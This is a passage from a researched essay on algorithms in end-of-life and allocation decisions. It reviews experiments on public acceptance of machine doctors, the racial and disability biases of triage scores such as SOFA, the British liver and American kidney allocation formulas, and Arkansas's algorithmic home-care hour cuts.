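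## Experiments and interviews on what people accept

Human sign-off is supposed to reassure patients and relatives as well as catch mistakes. In a series of eight experiments with 5,837 participants, Laakasuo and colleagues found that it did not fully reassure people about decisions to withdraw life support. Participants approved less of the decision when a machine had recommended it, even if a human doctor then reviewed the recommendation and decided. The detailed results are messier than the published summaries suggest, and they leave open how much of people's resistance is an objection to machines as such and how much is doubt that machines are good enough at the job.

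### A comatose patient in 2051

Most of the experiments used versions of one story, set in 2051, when machine learning lets doctors predict outcomes accurately. A man called Andy has been in a coma since a traffic accident five years ago, and a ventilator keeps him alive. A doctor reviews his data, concludes that he will most likely never regain consciousness, and either turns the ventilator off or leaves it on. Participants rated six statements about the decision, such as that the doctor "did what was right", from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the ratings into an approval score.

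The first experiment varied what the doctor decided and whether the doctor was a human or a robot. Its 628 English-speaking participants rated a human who turned the ventilator off 0.76 points higher than a robot that did the same. When the doctor left it on, the ratings of the human and the robot did not differ significantly. The second experiment found the same pattern among 301 Czech speakers, with a gap of 0.52 points. Some of the Czech participants came from science-fiction conventions and fan groups, so they may have been friendlier to robots than most people.

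In both samples, participants approved more of turning the ventilator off than of leaving it on, which the researchers had not expected. The robot's loss of approval therefore did not come from making the less popular choice. When Laakasuo and colleagues pooled their studies, humans who ended treatment or helped a patient die scored about a quarter of a standard deviation above the overall average, while machines that did so scored only 0.08 standard deviations below it. The apparent hostility to machines may therefore partly be extra approval for human doctors.

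In the next three experiments, one agent recommended what to do, and another reassessed the recommendation and decided. Both Finnish and English speakers approved more of turning the ventilator off when both agents were human than when an AI advised either a human or a robot. The third experiment, with 1,154 participants, added a case in which a human advised a robot, and asked everyone to judge both turning the ventilator off and leaving it on. Approval of turning it off again fell as machines replaced people, while approval of leaving it on hardly varied.

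These results look bad for sign-off, but participants may have been reacting more to the loss of an experienced doctor than to the AI. In the stories, the human adviser was a senior physician and the human who decided was a junior one, so replacing the adviser with an AI left only the junior doctor. A fairer test of sign-off would have had the senior physician review the AI's recommendation, as a hospital probably would for a decision this grave.

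### When the patient asks to die

In the fourth experiment the patient was conscious. He was elderly and terminally ill, felt that he was suffocating, and repeatedly asked his doctor to end his suffering. The 830 participants each read one of four versions, in which the doctor never started the respirator, removed it, relieved the patient's pain with a treatment that also killed him, or gave him drugs to end his life.

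In this experiment, participants approved significantly more of the human than of the machine in three of the four versions, including the one with lethal drugs. Only the removal of the respirator showed no significant gap. The human still scored 0.29 points higher there, and the margin of error included both no gap and one nearly as large as in the first experiment. The size of the gap did not differ significantly across the four versions, so the respirator result may be chance. These results do not support the abstract's claim that the gap disappeared, including for lethal injection. A University of Turku press release, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less* (2025), repeated that claim.

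Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people tolerate a machine that does what the patient wants. This fits their earlier finding that people accepted a robot nurse that respected a patient's refusal of medication but not one that medicated him by force. The hypothesis is reasonable and would be important for assisted dying, where the patient always asks. But the patient asked in all four versions, so his request alone cannot explain why one differed from the rest.

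### Competence and explanation

The fifth experiment used the comatose patient again and varied the doctor's reputation. Some participants read that the doctor worked with great precision and was praised by colleagues, while others read that the doctor constantly made mistakes. When the doctor was competent, participants approved about equally of a human and a robot turning the ventilator off. Unexpectedly, they approved more of a competent human leaving the ventilator on than of a competent robot doing so.

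| Decision judged | Participants in the experiment | Extra approval for humans, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor turns the ventilator off, English speakers | 628 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.04) |
| One doctor turns it off, Czech speakers | 301 | 0.52 (0.14 to 0.90) |
| Two humans turn it off, against teams with an AI adviser, Finnish speakers | 285 | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.94) |
| Two humans turn it off, against teams with an AI adviser, English speakers | 401 | 0.77 (0.45 to 1.08) |
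| One doctor removes a conscious patient's respirator at his request | 830 | 0.29 (−0.11 to 0.70) |
| A competent doctor turns the ventilator off | 1,089 | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| A competent doctor leaves it on | 1,089 | 0.47 (0.24 to 0.71) |

The fifth experiment suggests that much of the resistance to machines withdrawing treatment is doubt about their competence, because the resistance faded when people were told that colleagues praised the robot's precision. Such praise would give someone who thinks that Andy is owed a human decision-maker no reason to change her mind. Some people may still object on principle, since an average can hide a minority whose views stayed the same.

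An anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested that, because turning off a ventilator is irreversible, people who doubt a machine's prognosis will want it to be cautious, just as they might want a newly qualified doctor to be. This explains the early experiments well, but not why people would blame a competent robot for keeping a patient alive.

The sixth experiment tested whether people want explanations. All 1,097 participants read about a competent AI doctor that turned off life support. The AI used either a method it could explain, such as a decision tree, or one it could not, such as a deep neural network. Its stated accuracy in past cases ranged from 77 to 97 percent. Approval was slightly higher, by 0.21 points, when the method was explainable, and about 12 percentage points of extra accuracy made up for the lack of an explanation. Explainability accounted for less than 1 percent of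 the variation in approval. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that limited explainability partly accounts for the gap in approval between humans and machines, but this experiment included no human doctor, and people might have wanted an explanation from a human just as much.

### Judging the decision and judging who made it

In earlier studies, reported in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked a different question, whether a machine should decide at all, and found a more general aversion. In their first study, 242 Americans and Canadians read that either a human driver or a computer program would make life-and-death decisions in a new car. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the arrangement 4.33 with the human and 2.80 with the program, a very large difference by the standards of psychology. Further studies found the same aversion in decisions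 about parole, medicine and military strikes, and it persisted when participants were told that the machine's decision had turned out well.

Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor fully feel. They tried to reduce the aversion in three ways. Limiting the machine to advice helped, as did describing it as more expert than humans, but only when the description made its advantage very obvious. Describing it as more able to feel did not help.

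Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, denies that people have a general aversion to machines making decisions. If they did, he argues, they would rate all machine decisions lower, but experiments find that they do so only for some. The two sets of findings are compatible, because people can approve of a decision without approving of who made it. A woman can think that her brother chose the right treatment for their mother, for example, and still think that the choice was not his to make. Susienka's claim is about who decides, so Bigman and Gray's question comes closer to testing it. Greater expertise also reduced the aversion on that question, though less easily.

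Other researchers have measured blame, mostly with the trolley problem, in which someone must choose whether to sacrifice one person to save several. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) found that people blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for refusing, but blamed a robot more for refusing. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, reports similar patterns in the United States and Japan. In 13 further studies with 7,670 participants, published in 2025, Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people held humans and robots to broadly similar rules but blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to make the sacrifice. The researchers suggest that people sympathise with a human who faces an impossible choice but not with a robot, though they describe their evidence for this as mixed.

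People readily blame the machine, at least in trolley stories, and relatives who do so may go on to ask who installed it. This counts against Danaher's hope that machines can take over tragic choices so that nobody has to bear the blame.

The trolley results are hard to reconcile with those about life support, or even with each other. People judged the robot poorly for holding back in Malle's studies but for going ahead in Andy's case. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, found that undergraduates blamed an AI more than a human whichever option it chose, giving it 44 points on a 100-point scale against 32 for the human. When the only way to save five people was to push someone off a footbridge, the students' judgments depended on the act and not on who did it. No simple rule, such as that people don't want machines to cause deaths,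 fits all these results. Bonnefon, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI*, notes that the 2025 papers on trolleys and euthanasia report over 20 studies between them, and takes this as a sign of how much work a satisfying theory will take.

In the same special issue, Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* reports four studies, with 2,604 participants, on machines that only give advice. Participants expected these machines to put the greatest total benefit first and were reluctant to trust them. According to Bonnefon, they expected to disagree with the machine in future even when they agreed with its current advice. A family told that a model recommended withdrawing treatment may similarly suspect that it considered other patients' need for the bed, even if it did not.

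Bonnefon describes work on self-driving cars by Arnestad and colleagues, who found that people strongly want a human driver to be able to take back control. But once the driver has that option, people blame the machine less for a crash, even if the driver could not have acted in time. If people judge hospitals in the same way, the public will help put a doctor with two minutes per case into a moral crumple zone, where the doctor takes the blame for the algorithm's mistakes.

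### The same words under two labels

In nine studies published in 2025, with more than 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues came closer than approval scores do to measuring what it is like to be the patient. They gave people sympathetic replies written by a language model and told some participants that a human had written them. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than people who knew that they came from an AI, and they felt better after reading them. The difference was mainly in replies that expressed shared feeling and care. People also valued a supposedly human reply less if they suspected that its writer had used AI.

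This is evidence against part of the functional reply, which holds that the inner state of whoever helps a patient makes no difference to the benefit. That is true of pain relief, but comfort seems to depend partly on who the patient believes is offering it. A hospital that has a program write its condolences, and tells patients so, may therefore comfort them less than it expects.

However, the difference in these studies came from the participants' false belief about who wrote the message. A hospital could in principle provide the same comfort by lying about this. Most patients would surely feel cheated if they found out, which suggests they want someone to care about them, not just to feel that someone does. If machines do not care about anyone, they cannot supply this. But comforting a patient and deciding her treatment are separate tasks, and a doctor can follow a model's recommendation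 and still sit down with the family. The participants in these studies were also not waiting to hear whether a relative would live.

### What relatives and patients say

People who have made decisions for somebody else are less hostile to algorithms than the experiments might suggest. The 26 Americans interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* had all made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. When the interviewer described a preference predictor, 21 supported the idea, provided that it made surrogates' predictions more accurate. One recalled her grandmother saying that two heads are better than one. A woman deciding for her husband of over 60 years thought it might reassure her that she was "not alone in this mess".

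Twenty-four of the 26 said that the surrogate should decide whether and how to use the predictor. They reasoned that the surrogate has the responsibility and should therefore have the authority. One worried that compulsory use would "computerize the decision", and five feared that hospitals would use predictions to refuse expensive care. Among those who opposed the predictor, two thought that surrogates should choose what is medically best, whatever the patient would have wanted, and one feared that the algorithm would discriminate against minorities.

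Several interviewees recommended the predictor for other people but said they did not need it, because they knew what their relative wanted. Relatives are often wrong about this. The interview study cites French research in which about a third of intensive-care patients' relatives developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, rising to nearly 82 percent among those who had made end-of-life decisions. Much of the strain comes from not knowing what the patient wants, so confidence protects relatives even when they are wrong. A predictor could therefore relieve a daughter who has no idea what her father wanted, but distress one who was sure until she saw a prediction that contradicted her.

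Earlier surveys summarised in the interview study found that most patients want their relatives to decide for them, and that a majority would support a predictor if it made those relatives more accurate. Most also care more about getting the treatment they would have chosen than about sparing their families stress. They would presumably want a surrogate to consult an accurate predictor even if she preferred not to, so patients and surrogates disagree about who should control the tool, though both support it. Patients could settle this in advance by recording in a directive how they want others to decide for them, as well as which treatments they want. The interviewees were a convenience sample from three American cities. They were judging a tool that nobody had built, so they might stop supporting it if it made a prediction they thought was wrong.

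### From acceptance to a moral conclusion

People's disapproval of a robot that turns off a ventilator does not prove that the judgement is non-transferable, just as popular support would not have made the Seattle committee's preference for churchgoers fair. But attitudes affect whether a hospital can use an algorithm legitimately. A public hospital acts on behalf of the people who pay for it, and they may reasonably expect a say in how it makes decisions about their lives. Relatives who believe a machine ended their father's treatment may distrust the next doctor they meet and refuse care that would have helped them. A hospital should take these effects seriously even if the aversion is mistaken. If the mistake is about competence, the hospital can also publish the system's record and let people reconsider.

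There is still little evidence for any particular policy. Participants in most of Laakasuo and colleagues' experiments spent a few minutes online judging the treatment of an imaginary man. *Robots in the moral loop* makes the same criticism of the whole field, where most of the evidence comes from single encounters in laboratory studies. Many of the stories feature robots, and in Laakasuo's 2023 experiments the same decision could seem more or less moral depending on how creepy the robot looked. Those results may not apply to a score on a doctor's screen, which has no face. Laakasuo and colleagues also describe their studies as exploratory, because none of the hypotheses they registered in advance held up consistently.

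The stories also leave out facts that mattered greatly in Harish Rana's case. Andy has no parents in the story, and nobody knows what he would have wanted. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that future experiments could add a patient's refusal of resuscitation or a family's consent. Researchers could then tell participants that the doctor and the machine are equally accurate and that everyone close to Andy agrees, and ask whether he was still owed a human decision. People who said yes would be objecting on principle, but they would still need an argument to show they were right.

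## Triage scores and organ allocation in use

Many American hospitals have written rules for who would get a ventilator in a shortage and when staff would take it away. Britain and the United States also use formulas every day to rank people who need a liver or a kidney. Researchers have tested several of these formulas and found that each ranked some patients lower than its purpose justified.

### From blood tests to a place in the queue

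Most American plans for a shortage rely on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. According to *The SOFA score*, specialists developed it after a meeting in 1994 to describe how a patient's organs fail over time, not to predict who would die. Doctors score each of six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (worst), for a total of up to 24. They measure oxygen for the lungs, blood pressure for the circulation, bilirubin for the liver, platelets for clotting and, for the kidneys, creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. For the nervous system they use the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades how well a patient opens her eyes, speaks and moves.

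The best-known plan for turning this total into a priority is the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020), a model policy that hundreds of hospitals had adopted or were adopting that spring, according to UPMC, the university's hospital group. It adds points for short-term and longer-term survival:

| Points | Short-term survival | Longer-term survival |
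|---|---|---|
| 1 | SOFA below 6 | |
| 2 | SOFA 6 to 8 | Life expectancy under five years, even after recovery |
| 3 | SOFA 9 to 11 | |
| 4 | SOFA 12 or more | Death likely within a year, even after recovery |

The sum runs from 1 to 8, and patients with the lowest sums have the highest priority. A hospital may then sort patients into high-, intermediate- and low-priority groups and work out each day how many groups it can treat.

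Suppose one patient has a SOFA score of 5 and a heart condition that will probably kill her in four years. Another has a SOFA score of 7 and no such condition. Under an earlier version of the University of Pittsburgh's triage policy, she gets three points and he gets two, so he goes first, although she is more likely to leave hospital alive. The revised policy, *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), kept the criterion of expected death within a year but dropped the five-year one. The drafters reasoned that counting long-term life expectancy would penalise people whose disabilities or poverty shorten their lives. A patient with three years to live now ranks equally with one who has thirty, other things being equal.

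Sorting patients into a few bands produces many ties. New York's and Maryland's protocols break them by lottery, according to *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*. Pittsburgh's 2021 revision instead favours the younger patient when the age gap is large, for example a 45-year-old over an 85-year-old, because the younger patient has had less chance to live through life's stages.

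A patient's priority also depends on where she falls ill. Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found public guidance on allocating ventilators in only 26 states, and it varied significantly. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the same past patients. One gave the lowest priority to 4.3 percent of admissions and the other to 8.9 percent, with substantially different patients in each group.

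### Who may depart from the score

Under the Pittsburgh policy, a triage officer, rather than the treating doctor, decides whether a patient gets a ventilator. The officer is usually a specialist in critical or emergency care, helped by a nurse and an administrator if the hospital can spare them. The officer should finish the first assessment within 90 minutes and may use only the principles in the document. The policy separates the two jobs to keep the choice objective and to spare bedside doctors distress, much as the Seattle committee spared the kidney specialists.

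The officer therefore has less freedom than a doctor who signs off an algorithm's recommendation, because she has no authority to reject the ranking on moral grounds. Doctors still use clinical judgement, mainly to estimate life expectancy. The drafters left out a list of fatal conditions, on the advice of disability rights experts, so that doctors would assess each patient and not just match a diagnosis to the list.

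Relatives can appeal, but only on narrow grounds. If the patient never got a ventilator, they may argue only that the team miscalculated the score or misapplied a tie-breaker. If the team wants to remove a ventilator the patient is already using, an independent committee of at least three people decides the appeal by majority. Even this committee may not grant an appeal that objects to the framework itself. These limits protect the patients still waiting, but they mean nobody can say that the rule is wrong for a particular patient, as someone needed to say for Caroline Helm, the teenager the Seattle committee turned down.

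### The same score and different chances of survival

By the policy's own standard, ranking patients by SOFA is fair only if the score is well calibrated, meaning that the same score reflects the same chance of survival for everyone. In 2021, Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues tested SOFA and LAPS2, a score based largely on laboratory results, on 113,158 Black and white patients with sepsis or acute breathing failure at 27 hospitals. Given one patient who died and one who survived, SOFA rated the patient who died as sicker 68 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for LAPS2. Both scores predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among white patients. In a simulation of the triage bands, 9.4 percent of all Black patients were wrongly placed below the highest priority. Leaving creatinine out of SOFA reduced the error.

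Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, found the same problem in 111,885 intensive-care admissions at 118 American hospitals. Among patients in the top priority band under the Pennsylvania system, 2.7 percent of Black patients died, compared with 3.8 percent of white patients, which suggests that the cut-off was stricter for Black patients than their chances of survival warranted. Comparing only the scores and priority bands would have revealed little of this, because Black and white patients had the same median score, and 66.9 percent of Black patients' admissions and 68.0 percent of white patients' fell in the top band.

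Miller and colleagues raised the cut-offs for Black patients by two points, the amount needed to match the two groups' death rates, and counted how many Black patients moved up. In a severe shortage, when only the top band gets care, 15.6 percent of Black patients' admissions had wrongly lost priority under the Pennsylvania bands, 9.0 percent under New York's and 6.5 percent under Maryland's. In a mild shortage, the Pennsylvania figure fell to 2.3 percent, but that was still 379 of the 669 Black patients whom the hospital would have turned away.

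These patients were treated in 2014 and 2015, before COVID-19, and nobody had rationed their care. The Black patients were nearly eight years younger on average, and SOFA does not include age, so their age probably explains some of their better survival. A smaller difference remained after Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis. Among COVID-19 patients in *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, Black patients again had higher SOFA scores, but there was no significant difference in deaths.

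In the first group of patients studied for *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, adding age to the SOFA score brought predicted death rates closer to the actual rates for both Black and white patients. Among Black patients, 20.5 percent died, while SOFA had predicted 23.6 percent and SOFA with age predicted 22.7 percent. Among white patients, 25.9 percent died, and adding age raised the prediction from 22.9 to 24.6 percent. Age alone predicted COVID-19 deaths better than SOFA did, according to *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*. But a hospital that adds age to treat Black patients more fairly also gives older patients of every race a lower priority.

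Separate cut-offs for Black patients would also remove much of the error, but Pittsburgh's drafters saw major legal and political barriers to using a patient's race. In their revision, published 19 days after Ashana's study went online, they recommended LAPS2 as more accurate and better calibrated, and suggested an adjustment for patients from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods. The adjustment relies on a patient's address, so it misses poor patients in rich areas and helps rich patients in poor areas. Even with perfect predictions, poorer patients would tend to arrive sicker and rank lower, and the drafters wanted the adjustment to offset part of that disadvantage.

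The quick response was possible because the points and cut-offs were public and Miller's group could check them against a freely available database. A hospital that bought a secret model would have had to rely on the seller. Luckily, no hospital had yet put its crisis plan into effect when Ashana's study appeared, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, so the errors were still predictions about what the plans would do. Specialists proposed an updated score, SOFA-2, in 2025, and *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports that it predicts deaths slightly better than the original. A score can improve overall and still be wrong about one group, so hospitals would need to repeat the tests by race before using SOFA-2 for triage.

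### Disabled people's challenges in the United States

Some state plans explicitly named disabilities, and in March 2020 disability organisations complained about several of them to the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A 2010 Alabama document suggested that people with severe intellectual disabilities might be poor candidates for ventilators. The office closed its review in April, after the state took the document down and agreed not to apply it. Because the wording was published, the complainants could challenge it without waiting for a hospital to refuse someone.

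A patient's disability can worsen his triage score even when disability is not one of the criteria. For example, a man with cerebral palsy who has never been able to speak may be fully alert and able to follow instructions, but he gets the lowest mark for speech on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds two points to his SOFA score. If his other organs give him five points, the extra two move him out of Pittsburgh's top band. His lifelong inability to speak has no bearing on whether he will survive pneumonia. A doctor who knows him can see this, but a triage team would need permission to correct the score.

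HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024) is a federal rule for organisations that receive money from the department, as nearly all hospitals do. It updates the regulations under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, the 1973 law against disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. According to *Update on Texas v Kennedy* (2025), from the disability-rights organisation DREDF, the rule bans such discrimination in decisions including life-saving care, organ transplants and the allocation of ventilators in a pandemic. The rule also restricts the use of measures that discount extra years of life because of disability, as quality weights do when hospitals use them to rank patients.

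The 2024 Section 504 rule has survived in part. Seventeen states sued in September 2024, at first arguing that Section 504 itself was unconstitutional. If they had won that argument, the protections in medical treatment would have fallen with everything else. They dropped the claim in April 2025, according to AJMC's *DOJ Abandons Olmstead Defense as Texas v Kennedy Advances* (2026), and the remaining states focused on the requirement that public programmes serve disabled people in the community where possible rather than in institutions. The federal government then changed sides, and on 23 September 2026 a judge struck out the community-integration provisions nationwide and closed the case. Hess (2026), in *AAPD Statement on Ruling Vacating Community Integration Provisions in 2024 Section 504*, stresses that the ruling affects only those provisions and that Section 504 remains in force.

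The ban on discrimination in medical treatment therefore still stands, but it is less certain how vigorously the government will enforce it. In NPR's *Trump administration reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026), advocates said they doubted the government would enforce the right to community living that disabled people still have under other laws. The same government would have to act on a complaint about ventilator allocation, although the advocates were not discussing triage.

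### Germany's triage law

In December 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in favor of disabled people who had sued before any hospital had refused them a ventilator. Reuters' *German court rules that the disabled must get fair triage treatment* (2021) reported that the court found the state had violated the constitution by making no provision to protect them. A year later, parliament passed a triage statute for shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease.

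The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) describes the country's triage law. Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, not disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree. Nobody could take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. A hospital that followed Pittsburgh's 2021 revision would have broken this law by using age to break ties and by reallocating ventilators from deteriorating patients. It would probably also have broken the law by considering whether a patient was expected to die within the year.

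This time doctors challenged the statute in court, arguing that it violated their freedom of conscience and their freedom to practise their profession. In September 2025 the court rejected the first argument, because the doctors had described their work in general rather than particular decisions, but struck the statute down on the second. It held that a law may in principle restrict how doctors allocate treatment, but that the federal parliament had no power to pass this one, because the constitution leaves the subject to the sixteen German states. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court did not consider whether the criteria themselves were acceptable.

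The ruling voids the statute retroactively. Doctors are no longer bound by its criteria, as the law firm Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025) points out, but the duty the court imposed in 2021 remains. The states could pass their own laws, or the federal parliament could legislate through the law on contracts between doctors and patients, though it had earlier said it did not want to. Until one of them acts, disabled patients have a constitutional claim to protection, but no statute specifies what doctors must do.

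### The British liver score

Most countries rank patients who need a liver mainly by urgency, using a simple score that predicts how soon they will die without a transplant. In Britain, each transplant centre used to choose among its own patients. Planners used a simulation to compare that arrangement with three national alternatives: giving each liver to the patient who needed it most, to the one who would live longest after the transplant, or to the one who would gain the most from it. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that allocating by gain reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life across the population. Since March 2018 the national service has used this method to offer livers from donors declared dead by brain-death criteria.

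The Transplant Benefit Score puts this idea into practice. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, it uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, so the order of patients can change with each liver. The score is a subtraction:

benefit = expected years alive with this liver − expected years alive without a transplant

Both terms count only the next five years. If a patient has an even chance of dying immediately and an even chance of living through all five years, for example, her expected time alive is 2.5 years. Nobody can live more than five of the next five years, so a patient's benefit can never exceed five minus the time she would survive without a transplant. Two invented patients show why this matters for the young:

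| Patient | Years alive out of five, without transplant | Years alive out of five, with transplant | Benefit the score counts | Years gained over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 30 |
| Aged 62 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 12 |

The 62-year-old ranks first, although the younger patient would gain far more life. Even if the operation were certain to succeed, the younger patient's benefit could rise only to 2.0. The score does not deduct points for youth, but it leaves out any benefit after the fifth year, which is when a young patient whose liver is failing slowly would gain the most.

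There are good reasons for a limit. To predict survival over 25 years, statisticians have to study people who had transplants 25 years ago, when treatment was different. The 62-year-old is also in more immediate danger, and the 30-year-old may get a liver later. But older and sicker patients may keep joining the list ahead of her while she is too ill to work or raise a child. If whole lifetimes counted, though, old people would hardly ever come first. Pittsburgh's drafters shortened their horizon to one year to protect people with life-shortening disabilities, and the British limit gives older patients similar protection at the expense of some young ones.

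Liver cancer caused a different problem, because a patient with a small tumour may have a liver that still works fairly well, and ordinary blood tests then understate the danger that the cancer will spread. Many allocation systems therefore give cancer patients extra priority if they meet fixed criteria. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* argues that such criteria are crude, because patients with the same priority can have very different prospects. It also argues that patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common kind of liver cancer, still fare better than others on waiting time and deaths, and it recommends ranking everyone by benefit on a single scale.

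The British experience suggests that a single scale can go wrong too. In a letter to *The Lancet* in 2023, Attia and colleagues reported that the Transplant Benefit Score gave implausible results for cancer patients. It could predict that a patient would survive longer without a transplant if she had cancer than if she did not, which lowered her apparent benefit. One likely cause is that doctors put people with cancer on the list while their tumours are small and their livers still work, so in past records they may survive longer than other patients on the list. A model fitted to those records can associate cancer with longer survival without accounting for the danger of the tumour.

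A doctor looking at one patient's score would have been unlikely to notice this error, because 28 inputs affect the result. Researchers can find such an error by entering the same imaginary patient twice, with and without cancer, and checking which way the score moves. They need the formula but no patient records, and they could run this test before a service ranks anybody.

### The race term in the American kidney formula

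American patients who are not yet on dialysis start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney when their kidney function falls to 20 or below, measured in millilitres of blood filtered per minute. Doctors usually estimate this figure from creatinine, age and sex. For more than two decades, the standard formulas also included whether the patient was Black. In the studies behind them, Black participants had on average more creatinine in their blood than white participants with the same measured kidney function, so the formulas raised the estimate for everyone recorded as Black. A widely used 2009 version multiplied it by 1.159.

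A patient whose estimate without the race term is 18 qualifies if her record describes her as white. If it describes her as Black, the formula gives 20.9, and she has to wait until her kidneys get worse and the estimate without the race term falls to about 17.3.

Black patients were harmed both when a formula ignored this observation about creatinine and when one adjusted for it. SOFA makes no allowance for it, so their kidneys look worse than they are and they lose priority for a ventilator. The kidney formula did adjust, which made their kidneys look better, so they joined the transplant queue later. A general rule to ignore race, or to adjust for it, would have got one of the two cases wrong, so somebody had to trace how each formula's result affected the decision.

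A task force of the American Society of Nephrology recommended formulas without race in 2021. In July 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, banned the race-adjusted estimate for listing patients (Becker's Hospital Review, *Race-neutral formulas show promise in kidney transplant wait lists*). That helped future patients but left those already waiting with the dates the old formula had given them. The network then required hospitals to correct those dates. Every kidney transplant programme had until 3 January 2024 to confirm that it had told all its registered candidates about the policy and applied for corrections for everyone eligible (OPTN (2024)).

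UNOS's *New monitoring data shows kidney policies aimed at reducing health disparities* reports that by July 2023, six months after the policy took effect, more than 6,100 Black candidates had received extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. Waiting time counts heavily in the ranking, so this moved some people close to a transplant. A study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, summarised in HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026), found that transplant rates among Black patients rose after the policy began. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, though rates have since begun to decline. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes in those years may have contributed to the increase.

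Because the number of kidneys did not grow to match, each person who moved up the list moved others down. Those others had held their earlier places partly because the formula had kept someone else out, though they may still feel that they have lost their place. Restoring the waiting time puts both groups in roughly the order they would have had without the race term.

Hospitals could restore lost waiting time only with documentation. According to a sample letter to patients from the Organ Donation Alliance (2023), the hospital needs an old laboratory report with a race-adjusted kidney function result above 20 that falls to 20 or less when recalculated without the adjustment. Patients who had seen a doctor regularly were likely to have such a report, but someone with the same kidney disease who was uninsured during those years might not.

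The race term appeared in published formulas, and many laboratories printed a separate result for Black patients on reports that any doctor could read. This meant people could find the error, recalculate old results and work out who had lost time and how much. But publication did not compel anyone to do so, and for years doctors who could see the adjustment treated it as good science. The policy covered only people registered for a transplant, so it could not help patients who had died before the correction or whose doctors had never referred them because their estimated kidney function looked too high.

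## Home-care hours and insurance coverage set by algorithm

Anyone with the old kidney formula and a patient's blood test could recalculate the result, but people who depend on home care or nursing-home coverage often can't do the same because nobody has told them which facts counted, or even that a formula was used. Arkansas officials used a formula to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. UnitedHealth, the largest private insurer in Medicare, faces a lawsuit that accuses it of using a tool called nH Predict to decide when to stop paying for nursing-home care.

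### How Arkansas turned answers into hours

ARChoices is an Arkansas programme funded by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Its aides wash, dress and feed elderly and disabled people who might otherwise need a nursing home. Before 2016, a nurse visited each applicant and decided how many hours of help to allow (The Markup, 2020). In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services took that decision away from the nurses.

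Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the lawyers who sued the department, explains the new procedure. The nurse still visited and asked more than 280 questions. For tasks such as eating or getting on and off the toilet, she generally scored the person from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). Software then used only about 60 of the answers to sort the person into one of 23 "Resource Utilization Groups". The sorting worked like a flow chart, in which one step might check whether the person used a ventilator and another whether a score reached some threshold. A person's group alone determined their weekly hours of care, and the nurse could not change them.

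Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor, had developed the groups. They indicate how much care one kind of person needs relative to another, but state officials chose the hours. If people in one group need twice as much help as people in another, giving them 40 and 20 hours would fit the research as well as giving them 30 and 15. According to Legal Aid, the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind the hours it chose.

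### The people who lost hours

Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiff hands. For years she had 56 hours of help a week, the most the old rules allowed. An aide got her up in the morning, came back at lunch, and put her to bed at night. In 2016 an assessor typed her answers into a computer and told her she would get 32 hours, although her condition had not improved. She began working out whether to give up trips to church or a clean house. Nurses would say, "It's not me; it's the computer," recalls Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who took up cases like hers.

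Ethel Jacobs was 90 and bedridden, with advanced dementia and a feeding tube. Aides looked after her while her son was at work. Her home-care hours fell from 46 to 35, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). Bradley Ledgerwood, a city councillor with cerebral palsy, also lost hours. His mother had given up her job to care for him, and the state paid her for the hours it allowed, so the family lost income too.

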